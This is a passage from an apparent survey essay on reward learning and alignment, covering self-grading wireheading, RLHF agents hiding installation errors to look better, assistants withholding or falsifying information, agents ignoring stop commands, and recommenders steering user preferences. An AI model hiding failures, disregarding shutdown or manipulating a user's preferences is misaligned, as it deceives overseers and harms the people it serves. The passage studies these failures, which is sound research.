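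Africa and Ting (2025) ran a related test in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Two language models of modest size, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, completed a task and then graded their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external measure of quality. When Llama wrote summaries and its grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, quality was about 0.20.

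Cutting the link between grade and reward reduced the inflation but ended it only on some tasks. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. On arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, where the right answer is clear, the excess disappeared once the grades no longer set the reward. The experiment shows that a model inflates a score much more when doing so raises its reward. It doesn't test decoupled approval, because the model couldn't tamper with the external reward. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a direct reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it.

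Chatbots raise a further difficulty, because the action is the text itself. In REALab, the query was the name of an action, and submitting it did nothing to the blocks. A person who rates an answer has to read it, whether or not the system ever sends it to a user. If reading a misleading answer makes her rate it 5 points too high, it scores 5 and the honest answer scores 1, however rarely the model gives misleading answers. The 20% threshold therefore no longer applies, and drawing a separate action makes no difference.

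In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed how features of an answer can distort training even if raters judge quality well. They trained a language model so that, for prompts containing "can you", its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. Another model ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But the good answers usually contained the word, so the reward model fitted to these rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similar pairs. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

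Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and the keyword on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise in practice. A survey of people produced the same pattern as the ranking model. The better answer contained the word and the worse one didn't in 36% of pairs, while the reverse was true in 1.3%. The distortion comes from which answers the model produces for rating, so collecting ratings on separately drawn answers from the same model would reproduce it.

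## When the agent misreads the human

Unlike an assistant that maximizes its user's approval, one that treats her feedback as evidence can allow for her mistakes. How well it does this depends on its model of how she gives feedback. If that model is wrong, the assistant can serve her as badly as one that maximizes her approval.

Suppose the assistant choosing between plan A and plan B believes that leading answers are 90% reliable, like neutral ones. It expects 7.2 from either question, so any small convenience, such as a shorter wording, can make it ask the leading one. It then carries out whichever plan she names, and she gets 4.9, the same as from the signal-maximizing assistant. If its error is a little larger, it leads her on purpose, because an assistant that believes leading answers are 95% reliable expects 7.6 from them.

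### Why more answers don't fix the model

An assistant with many users should notice that something is wrong. If half of them want plan A and answers to leading questions are 90% reliable, it should hear "A" half the time, but it hears "A" 95% of the time. However, at least two explanations fit all the answers it hears.

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who want plan A | 50% | 95% |
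| Answers to the neutral question | true 90% of the time | "A" or "B" at random |
| Answers to the leading question | "A" 95% of the time, whatever they want | always true |
| How often the neutral question gets "A" | 50% | 50% |
| How often the leading question gets "A" | 95% | 95% |

Asking every user both questions wouldn't distinguish the explanations, because the two answers are statistically independent under either one. But the explanations call for opposite behavior. Under the second, the leading question is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8, so the assistant should keep asking it. An assistant that assumes half its users want plan A can reject the second explanation, but that assumption comes from its designer.

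Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, cite a general result of this kind by Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), that without further assumptions, a person's behavior is not enough to learn both how she makes choices and what she values. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, hence the 2018 paper's title, *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*.

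### Armstrong and Shah on rigging

Someone who keeps returning to a restaurant for its Sichuan hot pot, and recommends it to her friends, probably likes hot pot. But if she owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes cooks the dish, her visits are hardly evidence that she does. An assistant needs assumptions about how to interpret her behavior in each case, which Armstrong calls bridging assumptions.

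Shah argued in a comment that assistance games avoid the problem of an agent tricking its own learning process. Each game has one true reward function by definition, and an optimal assistant holds consistent Bayesian beliefs about it, so the assistant can't expect its own actions to push those beliefs in a chosen direction. An agent can trick its own learning process only if it chooses actions using information that its belief updates leave out.

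Armstrong's reply, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020), describes how the same behavior can arise from the reward function the agent infers. A person normally refuses heroin if asked first, and normally says yes if given it and then asked. Suppose an assistant knows both facts and assumes, as assistance games do, that she knows her own reward function and wants to communicate it. It then has to find a reward function under which both answers are correct. One such function makes heroin bad for her if she is asked first and good for her if she has already received it. Under that function, the best plan is to give her heroin without asking, even though no part of the agent has tricked another.

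The plan A assistant can go wrong in the same way. If it assumes that people always answer truthfully, it concludes that how it phrases a question determines what she wants. Its beliefs are consistent, but it behaves exactly like the signal-maximizing assistant.

Designers can't simply forbid reward functions that depend on what a person says, because some assistants have a legitimate reason to persuade people, such as a surgical assistant that needs a patient's consent. The difficulty is defining which persuasion is acceptable. Armstrong also doubts that letting the user object is much protection against a very capable assistant. If the assistant can already predict when the user would say "don't", it learns nothing new from hearing it, and the protection depends on how the assistant interprets the pattern of objections.

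Shah agreed with much of this. He had claimed only that an optimal assistant won't rig its learning relative to the prior in an assistance game, not that writing down such a game makes a system safe. He also agreed that updating on the assumption that people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe". Armstrong acknowledged that he had misread Shah's original point.

Both claims are correct. Shah is right that if an optimal assistant manipulates its user, the designer should look for a mistake in the prior or the human model, since the assistant isn't working around them. Armstrong's examples show that consistent updating doesn't make the human model true, and that it doesn't help a user who is given heroin without being asked.

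### Corrections that the agent ignores

The assistant's model of the human also determines how much weight it gives a correction, and an assistant with an accurate model is sometimes right to ignore one. Suppose the user answers "A" to the neutral question and then says "no, B", and each answer is wrong 10% of the time independently of the other. The odds return to even, so plan A is worth 5 and plan B is worth 3. The assistant carries out plan A, which on average serves her better than following her last answer. If she says "B" once more, the odds become 9 to 1 in favor of plan B and the assistant switches.

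In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always follows orders with one that estimates its user's reward from her orders and decides whether to obey. With a perfect model, the second robot can always do better. With an imperfect model, the result depends on the kind of error. If the model is missing something the user cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more and still earns more reward than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

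They also note that a robot acting on whichever reward function best explains its orders so far should nearly always obey the first order, because some reward function will usually explain a single order. If the robot would disobey the first order, its model is probably missing something, and the robot should become more obedient.

A missing possibility can do much more damage when the correction is an order to stop. Suppose the assistant has begun plan A and the user tells it to stop because the plan is deleting her files. The designer never considered this harm, so every reward function the assistant considers gives plan A a value of 10 or 0 and stopping a value of 0. Under all of them, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the assistant can only interpret her protests as errors, however many she makes.

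Suppose instead that the designer had assumed a 1% probability that plan A is harmful, with a value of −100 to her, and that she says "stop" 90% of the time if the plan is harmful and 1% of the time otherwise. Hearing "stop" once would then raise the probability of harm from 1% to 48%. If the assistant valued a harmless plan A at 9, the expected value of continuing would fall to about −43, and it would stop. Allowing for unexpected harms, as Milli and colleagues recommend, therefore makes the assistant more obedient, but only for harms that someone thought to include.

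In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs scenarios in which programmer errors in the set of reward functions remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) He argues for systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than systems whose obedience requires an entire prior and set of reward functions to be right. He also discusses difficulties with simple ways of building such a system.

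Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls a related difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. An uncertain agent defers to its user because her corrections contain information. The more it learns, the less information each correction adds, and an agent that has learned everything it can has no reason to defer. This is harmless if the agent has learned the right reward function, but if the right one was never among its candidates, it becomes confident in a wrong one and stops deferring when she most needs to correct it. *Human Control* (2023) similarly concludes that inaccurate priors undermine the user's ability to redirect the agent when it has made an important error.

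A correction can also give the assistant too little information even if the user never makes mistakes. Suppose a scheduling assistant thinks it equally likely that she can meet only on Monday or that Monday and Tuesday suit her equally well. She moves a meeting to Monday. She would always do this in the first case and half the time in the second, so the probability that only Monday works rises from 1/2 to just 2/3. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this an inference ceiling and connects it to agents that resist correction. The ceiling arises when the assistant assumes that she acts only for her immediate benefit and isn't trying to teach it anything. The robot that misread the single paperclip and staple made the same assumption.

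### Rewarding what looks good

So far the user has known what she was judging, but often she sees only part of it. Lang and colleagues analyze RLHF with a person who sees only a log of what the agent did. She forms a belief about what happened and compares logs by how good she thinks the results are. The standard method fits a reward model as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the model learns how good each result looks to her, and the agent maximizes that.

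In their example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which always works, and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. The agent can run it normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that discards error messages. If the agent hides a failure, the log looks the same as if it had stopped after installing the drivers. Suppose the person considers these two explanations equally likely when she sees such a log.

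| Result | True value | How it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA works | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

Installing normally is truly worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and it looks worth the same to the human. Hiding errors is truly worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but it looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, where −2 is the average of −5 and 1. The agent therefore learns to hide errors. It stops only if the human thinks a log without a CUDA message hides a failure more than 5/6 of the time.

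Making the person more suspicious doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and she is 90% sure that a log without a CUDA message means a failure was hidden. Stopping after the drivers is the best choice, worth 1, but to her it looks worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. A normal installation attempt is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5. Because this is higher than −4.4, the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, to avoid looking dishonest.

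Lang and colleagues call the first behavior *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent raises its apparent performance by making the person overestimate it more. The second is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up true reward to keep her from underestimating it. They prove that if what the person sees is fully determined by the state of the world, then an agent that RLHF steers away from the truly best behavior must show at least one of the two. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of Lang's coauthors, illustrates both with his childhood chores. Sweeping dirt under the couch was deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room while his parents were trying to watch television, so that they would see it, was overjustification. He adds that the definitions deliberately leave out what the agent intends or understands, since trial and error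 is enough to produce the behavior.

Treating the feedback as evidence, with a correct model of what the person sees and believes, removes some of these mistakes. In three of four test cases, a version of the method that used the correct model found the best behavior where standard RLHF had not, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the example with the 50% success rate, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so the person's comparisons reveal only an average of the values of success with and without discarded errors. A reward function that greatly favors success with discarded errors fits her feedback as well as the true one does. An assistant that considered every compatible reward function wouldn't have to choose that one, but the weight it gave each would depend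 on its prior, because her feedback can't distinguish them. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback does determine the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

Perfect feedback on everything people can check doesn't guarantee that an AI system will be honest about the rest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a system that answers questions about the weather. Developers can check its answers about measured temperature, but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. A system that reports what it believes and one that gives the answer developers would judge true can do equally well in training. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback and behavior can be certain to produce the honest system.

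### When a helpful assistant hides things

Even an assistant that shares its user's goals exactly can have a reason to restrict what the user sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistance games in which neither the assistant nor the user sees everything. An assistant *interferes* if it could have given the user more information with the same effect on the world.

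An assistant may interfere with what a person sees in order to learn her preferences. In one example from Emmons and colleagues, a user chooses between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot about whether a machine has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both available machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only her taste in brands. The assistant will later schedule jobs for her and needs to know which type of processor she prefers, so it makes one machine look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. Everitt and colleagues describe how direct learning leaves the agent an incentive to make feedback more informative, and here the assistant follows that incentive by showing her something false. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preferences freely, but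 they point out that real communication takes time and effort.

An assistant may also withhold information because it expects the user to make mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that shows only which option is better. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to what she thinks each option is worth.

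- With the summary, she thinks the better option is worth 4 on average and picks it 98.2% of the time, for an expected value of 0.982 × 4 = 3.93.
- With the manual, she picks the better option 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an expected value of about 0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 6.99 = 3.86.

The assistant therefore does slightly better by keeping the manual from her. The advantage comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If she would read the manual carefully, the assistant gains nothing by withholding it, and she loses whatever else she could have learned from it.

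How much an assistant hides can depend heavily on how carefully it assumes the user chooses. Emmons and colleagues simulated a user choosing among five products. She could see one attribute of each product. The assistant could see a different attribute of two of them, and it could hide products' attributes from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as much as possible, which in effect made the choice for her. When she chose more carefully, hiding too much destroyed information that only she had. An assistant that underestimated her competence would take over decisions she could have made better herself.

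Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, even if she is less certain. Few users know their assistant's policy, and the user with the two machines could make her choice only because she believed the false description. Developers may also find it hard to tell this kind of hiding from the kind Lang and colleagues describe.

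### Random and systematic errors

The answers to the neutral question contain *random* errors. If the user answers it three times, with independent errors, and the assistant goes with the majority, the assistant is right 97.2% of the time instead of 90%. The answers to the leading question contain a *systematic* error, which pushes in the same direction each time, so asking it three times usually produces "A" three times.

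Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write each rating as a sum:

rating = true reward + systematic bias + noise

Suppose a helpful answer has a true reward of 1 and a flattering one has 0, but raters add 2 to anything that flatters them. With more raters, the noise averages out and the average ratings settle at 1 for the helpful answer and 2 for the flattering one, so the agent only becomes more certain of the wrong ranking. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that any algorithm that learns to maximize the average rating then loses a constant amount of true reward per step, indefinitely.

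An agent can also exploit random errors if it optimizes against a fixed set of ratings. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and one rater scores each of them once with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. An agent that maximizes the recorded scores will choose the answer with the highest score, which will be about 2.5 too high on average. Collecting new ratings of that answer corrects this error but not systematic errors. An agent that treats feedback as evidence can correct for either kind of error if its model of the human includes it, and it is at risk mainly from systematic errors that the model leaves out.

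### Estimating how reliable each rater is

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) tries to detect unreliable feedback by looking for disagreement. The method reduces the reward for an action when raters disagree about it, or when several copies of the agent's value estimate disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in tests on small grids and simulated robots, with simulated raters.

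The method assumes that the error in the reward grows with disagreement between raters. This is plausible for random errors but fails for errors that raters share. If three people all give a persuasive wrong answer 9 out of 10, they don't disagree, so the method discounts nothing. In the plan A example, the test would even favor the leading question, because three people who want the same plan all give the same answer 86% of the time if the assistant leads them and 73% of the time if it asks neutrally.

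Ghasemi and Crowley don't rely on agreement. Their agent occasionally checks ratings against a few facts that it knows independently, which they call axioms, and reduces the weight of raters who contradict them. The weight w of a rater who gave rating y, when the axiom gives z, becomes

new w = w × exp(−η × |y − z|)

where η sets the speed of the adjustment. In a 10 × 10 grid, stepping into lava costs 50, and the agent knows this. Four out of five simulated raters report a cost of only 1, and they also praise a worthless "candy" square. With η = 0.5, a single check on lava divides their weight by more than 40 billion. The agent then ignores their praise of the candy and learns to reach the real goal. Methods that trust the majority fail once more than half of the raters share a bias, while this one worked with 80% biased raters in the grid, with a simulated hopping robot and in a simple choice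 among ten options.

The grid test succeeds because the raters who are wrong about candy are also wrong about lava, where the agent can check them. The agent would still give full weight to a rater who reported lava accurately but praised the candy. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that raters who want to keep their influence have to limit their bias, but the proof assumes that the axioms are an unbiased guide to the true reward. People have to write the axioms by hand, which they call the main limitation of their method. The agent also can't recover the true reward if every rater is biased.

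A single weight per rater also works poorly for errors that the agent causes. The user who chooses between plan A and plan B answers reliably when the assistant asks neutrally but not when it leads her. If the assistant checks her only on neutral questions, it will give her a high weight and then trust her answers to leading questions.

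## When the human's preferences change

In the plan A example, the user wanted one plan from the start, and the assistant only had to find out which. But people change their minds, sometimes because of the system they are using. When they do, an agent that treats feedback as evidence of a fixed reward has a problem that better inference can't solve, because there may be no fixed reward to infer.

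### One reward per episode

An assistance game keeps the reward parameter θ fixed for a whole episode, and Shah relied on this in his exchange with Armstrong about heroin. He wrote that a person might want heroin in one episode and not in another, but can't start wanting it partway through an episode. He accepted that this may happen in the real world. The assistant's policy would then be suboptimal, and its behavior would be unclear because it would depend on how the policy generalizes to situations the game left out.

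Suppose an assistant writes a weekly report for a user who prefers detailed reports to simple ones. Each week she says which kind she prefers, and 90% of her answers match her true preference. After a year of answers in favor of detail, she starts a new job and begins to prefer simple reports. An assistant that assumes a fixed preference treats her new answers as errors, and needs 53 of them to outweigh the 52 old ones. If it allows a 5% chance each week that her preference has switched, two new answers are enough to conclude that it has.

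Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated assistance game in which θ can differ from round to round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. This model covers a preference that changes because the human takes a new job, but not one that changes because of something the assistant did. They prove that when the sequence isn't fixed in advance, there are fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance.

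### Talking the user round

In the example from Uesato and colleagues, a personal assistant might make its user easier to satisfy by shifting her preferences toward ones that simple rules can describe. Suppose a detailed report is worth 6 to her and a simple one 2. If she came to prefer simple reports, each one would be worth 10 to her, because the assistant writes them perfectly. The assistant can use the first week's report to persuade her, but that report would then be worth only 2 to her.

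Over ten weeks, the signal-maximizing assistant can get a total rating of 2 + 9 × 10 = 92 by persuading her to prefer simple reports, or 10 × 6 = 60 by leaving her preferences alone, so it persuades her. The leading question in the plan A example produced false answers, but here every rating is honest, since she really does prefer simple reports afterward.

An assistant that treats her ratings as evidence of a fixed preference expects that talking to her won't change what she wants. It calculates a total value of 2 + 9 × 6 = 56 for talking to her and 60 for writing detailed reports, so it writes the reports. This protects her preference only because the assistant falsely believes it can't change. Suppose the designer corrects that belief and has the assistant maximize how much she values each report in the week she gets it. The total for talking to her is then 92, compared with 60 for detailed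 reports, so the assistant persuades her to change her preference, even if it always knows exactly what she wants.

A current-reward-function agent scores future reports by the human's present preference. The version that ignores later changes to its reward function expects 56 from persuading her to change her preference, which is less than it expects from not persuading her, so it doesn't. The version that takes those changes into account expects that, after persuading her, it would write simple reports worth 2 each by her present preference, for a total of 20. It doesn't persuade her either, but it has a reason to hide an article that might change her mind.

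A counterfactual agent uses the preference she would have had under a safe policy, such as sending detailed reports without comment. When her new job changes her mind, the agent adapts, because the same thing would have happened under the safe policy. But if the agent accidentally sends her a simple report and she finds she likes it, it ignores her request for more, because the safe policy would never have shown her one.

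| Design | Talks her round | Response when a new job changes her mind | Response when an accidental simple report changes her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-maximizing | Yes | Adapts | Adapts |
| Evidence of a fixed preference | No | Adapts slowly | Adapts slowly |
| Evidence of a changing preference, each week scored by that week's preference | Yes | Adapts | Adapts |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | No | Adapts | Adapts |
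| Current reward function, considering later changes | No | Adapts, but would have prevented the change | Adapts, but would have prevented the change |
| Counterfactual | No | Adapts | Ignores her |

The current-reward-function agent that ignores later changes does best here, partly because the user starts out with a preference that nobody has manipulated.

### A model with several reward functions

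Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare such designs in a single formal model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change θ as well as the state of the world s, with probabilities

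T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state θ has a reward function R_θ, which can score any step, including one that happens while the person is in a different state. The same step can therefore have several scores, and the model has no rule for choosing among them. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Doing so makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and not doing so returns him to his natural state. He starts out in his natural state and judges each step as follows:

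| | Show nothing | Show a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes total reward, with each step scored as Bob judges it at the time. Over two steps, always showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, and never doing so scores 20. Over three steps the scores are 100 and 30, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the gap keeps growing with more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for deterministic settings with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

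They compare eight objectives. Over ten steps, these give the following scores for Bob:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | 100 | −1,000 |
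| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how he develops | 100 | ruled out |
| Myopic reward | Bob's at the present step only | 10 (first step) | −100 (first step) |
| Privileged reward | That of whichever Bob the designer chooses | 100 or −1,000 | −1,000 or 1,000 |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's, and each must find the policy at least as good as inaction | allowed | ruled out |

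### Influence or inaction

The final-reward objective favors influence even over a single step, by 100 to 10, because Bob gives his judgment after his preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues consider it the closest match to standard RLHF for language models, where raters judge an answer after reading it. They consider the real-time objective the match for recommenders that maximize clicks. Both matches depend on simplifying assumptions about how the systems are trained.

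The real-time objective can override a preference that a person holds both before and after she is altered. In another example, a person in her original state values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In her altered state, she values them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction by 5 in both states, but over ten steps the system scores 185 by influencing her on every step except the last, compared with 50 for leaving her alone. Because the objective puts scores from the two states on the same scale, it favors whichever state produces larger numbers.

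The initial-reward objective protects Bob only if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it favors showing him conspiracy theories permanently, and steering him back if he ever recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the system on his new feedback may not help, since he would ask for the same thing again. The natural shifts objective does better. It favors showing him one conspiracy theory and then stopping, because without the system he would have recovered after the first step.

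Both objectives fail in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Judged by his ambition, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would later rate each step at −10. A system that replans at each step using his current preferences also pushes him into poetry, but stops once he dislikes it. Carroll and colleagues say this system is essentially the current-reward-function agent that ignores later preference changes.

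This doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues' proofs about current-reward-function agents. Such an agent gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences, which is a side effect of his becoming a poet. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person develop differently than he would if the agent did nothing. Their definition is more useful for predicting what will happen to Derek, while Everitt and colleagues' narrower one identifies what the agent would try to bring about.

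Shortening the system's horizon removes some kinds of influence but leaves others. A recommender that considers one step at a time doesn't convert Bob, but it does serve clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon accounts for that loss, which Carroll and colleagues say was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and its developers keep retraining the predictor on the results. With accurate predictions and stable users, this process converges to the policy that a long-term planner would choose.

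Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoided every outcome that Carroll and colleagues judged undesirable in their five main examples. But the constrained objective led to inaction in all five (counting a recommender system's default of showing ordinary news as inaction), and ParetoUD did in four. ParetoUD does permit some influence. In another example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which is better, but both would think staying undecided is worse, so the system may encourage either.

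Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either causes undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They built small examples to show that each failure is possible, so the examples don't indicate how often it would occur. They also say that readers may disagree with their judgments. However, they assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes θ, and a real designer would have to choose an objective without this knowledge.

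### Revision while the agent runs

Armstrong and colleagues concede that their own conditions face a related difficulty, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers must therefore work out a great deal rigorously in advance to make a process unriggable.

In the report example, suppose the user has a setting for the kind of report she wants, and the assistant treats the setting as defining its reward. If the assistant just does its work, there is a 20% chance that she switches to simple reports within ten weeks. If it keeps praising simple reports, the chance is 70%. The expected reward function depends on the assistant's policy, so the process is riggable. To make it unriggable, the designer would have to ensure that she is equally likely to switch whatever the assistant does. But then she couldn't switch in response to bad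 detailed reports, and the setting is meant to allow that kind of correction.

There is no conflict if switching only reveals what she wanted all along, because an assistant with an accurate human model can't shift its own average belief. The conflict concerns decisions that settle what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* describes a case that could be read either way, in which someone organizing a desk tries out arrangements to find out what she likes. It assumes that she is discovering a reward that already exists, so a robot can help by influencing which arrangements she tries. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues instead that people construct their preferences through interaction, and that a standard based on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects a person's agency from one that gets her agreement by shaping what she wants.

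Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify. They don't propose one.

### Which changes should count

If only some changes of mind are legitimate, an agent could follow those and ignore the rest. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) proposes this for moral preferences that shift over time. A change counts as legitimate if the person's later decisions reflect well-formed preferences, but a designer might ignore decisions the person made without deliberating over all the information. The paper suggests that developers could reweight the training data to follow a legitimate change, and use methods that are robust to noise when the answers merely fluctuate. But to choose between these techniques, developers have to know what caused the change, which the answers alone may not show.

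Carroll and colleagues support this objection with a variant of Bob's example. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, to work out. When she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, and when she is energized, she values them at 100 and −100. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but the numbers and transitions are the same in both examples, so no rule that uses only the numbers can allow one and forbid the other.

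One reply is that the numbers must be wrong, because Bob would object more strongly if he really minded becoming a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps, his natural self would have to value the first conspiracy theory below −800 to make inaction the better policy. But if his natural self may adjust his scores to get his way, the conspiracy theorist may raise his own in response, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this back-and-forth has no stable end.

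Another reply is to put more into the reward function, such as the person's opinion of how she came to change. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any objective, there is an ordinary decision process with a single fixed reward, defined over whole histories, that has the same optimal policies. A defender of assistance games can therefore insist that a fixed reward exists in principle. But the theorem doesn't help a designer find that reward, and trying to learn it from feedback will give answers that depend on the person's state at the time.

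ParetoUD avoids the question of legitimacy by requiring every possible version of the person to agree. This gives a veto even to versions that could only result from manipulation. If a system could turn someone into a fanatic, the fanatic's objections would limit what the system may do for that person, even if it never manipulates them.

Designers can also influence how a person expresses her preferences without trying to change the preferences themselves. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses training and interface design to make people's comparisons better match what the reward-learning method assumes. Changing only the wording of the question made a meaningful difference and improved the learned reward function, although the effect varied between environments and preference models. This influence helps people communicate, and the designers chose it before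 any agent could gain from it. However, an agent rewarded for certain answers could exploit the same sensitivity to wording.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* empowers the user by keeping her options open, which makes it less important to know which of her preferences count. But people sometimes ask for fewer options. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. An empowering assistant would tend to keep fast food available, and so fail to give her the help she first asked for.

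## What trained systems do with feedback

Most of the arguments so far concern optimal agents. The signal-maximizing assistant asks a leading question because that scores 9.8 instead of 8, and the argument assumes that it discovers this and acts on it. A trained neural network may not pursue the quantity that its training rewards, in which case incentives derived for ideal optimizers could be a poor guide to what it does.

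### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning usually won't produce a network whose main goal is reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward. His argument covers policy gradient methods such as PPO.

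Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were mostly about trash. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, because training never reinforced a decision it made for the sake of a press. A robot that cares about clearing trash even has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead. It would then behave much like the current-reward-function agent that takes later changes into account, and share that agent's drawback. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, remarks that such an AI would probably want to control the button to prevent updates to its values that it doesn't endorse.

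Turner also answers two common arguments for the opposite view. One relies on theorems proving that certain algorithms converge to the reward-maximizing policy. Those theorems assume that the agent explores thoroughly, but a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so they don't apply to real agents. If they applied to people, anyone for whom drugs would be extremely rewarding would end up crossing the world to take them.

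The other argument is that training selects agents for high reward and so must produce agents that seek it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favors robots that go to red objects as much as it favors robots that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main aim.

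Paul Christiano, who proposed the approval-directed agent, disagreed in a comment on Turner's essay. He wrote that a system that understands the world well will tend to score higher by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he usually expects training to select the first policy over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this depends on how often seeking reward and doing the task lead to different actions. If they differ only when the system seizes control of the reward process, the difference might never come up in training. But a system that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the person will rate highest. This makes Turner's argument weaker for human feedback than for the robot with the button, where every press was deserved.

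Steve Byrnes, another commenter, pointed out that regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, can lead training to favor a policy that scores slightly lower. He would soften Turner's claim to say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

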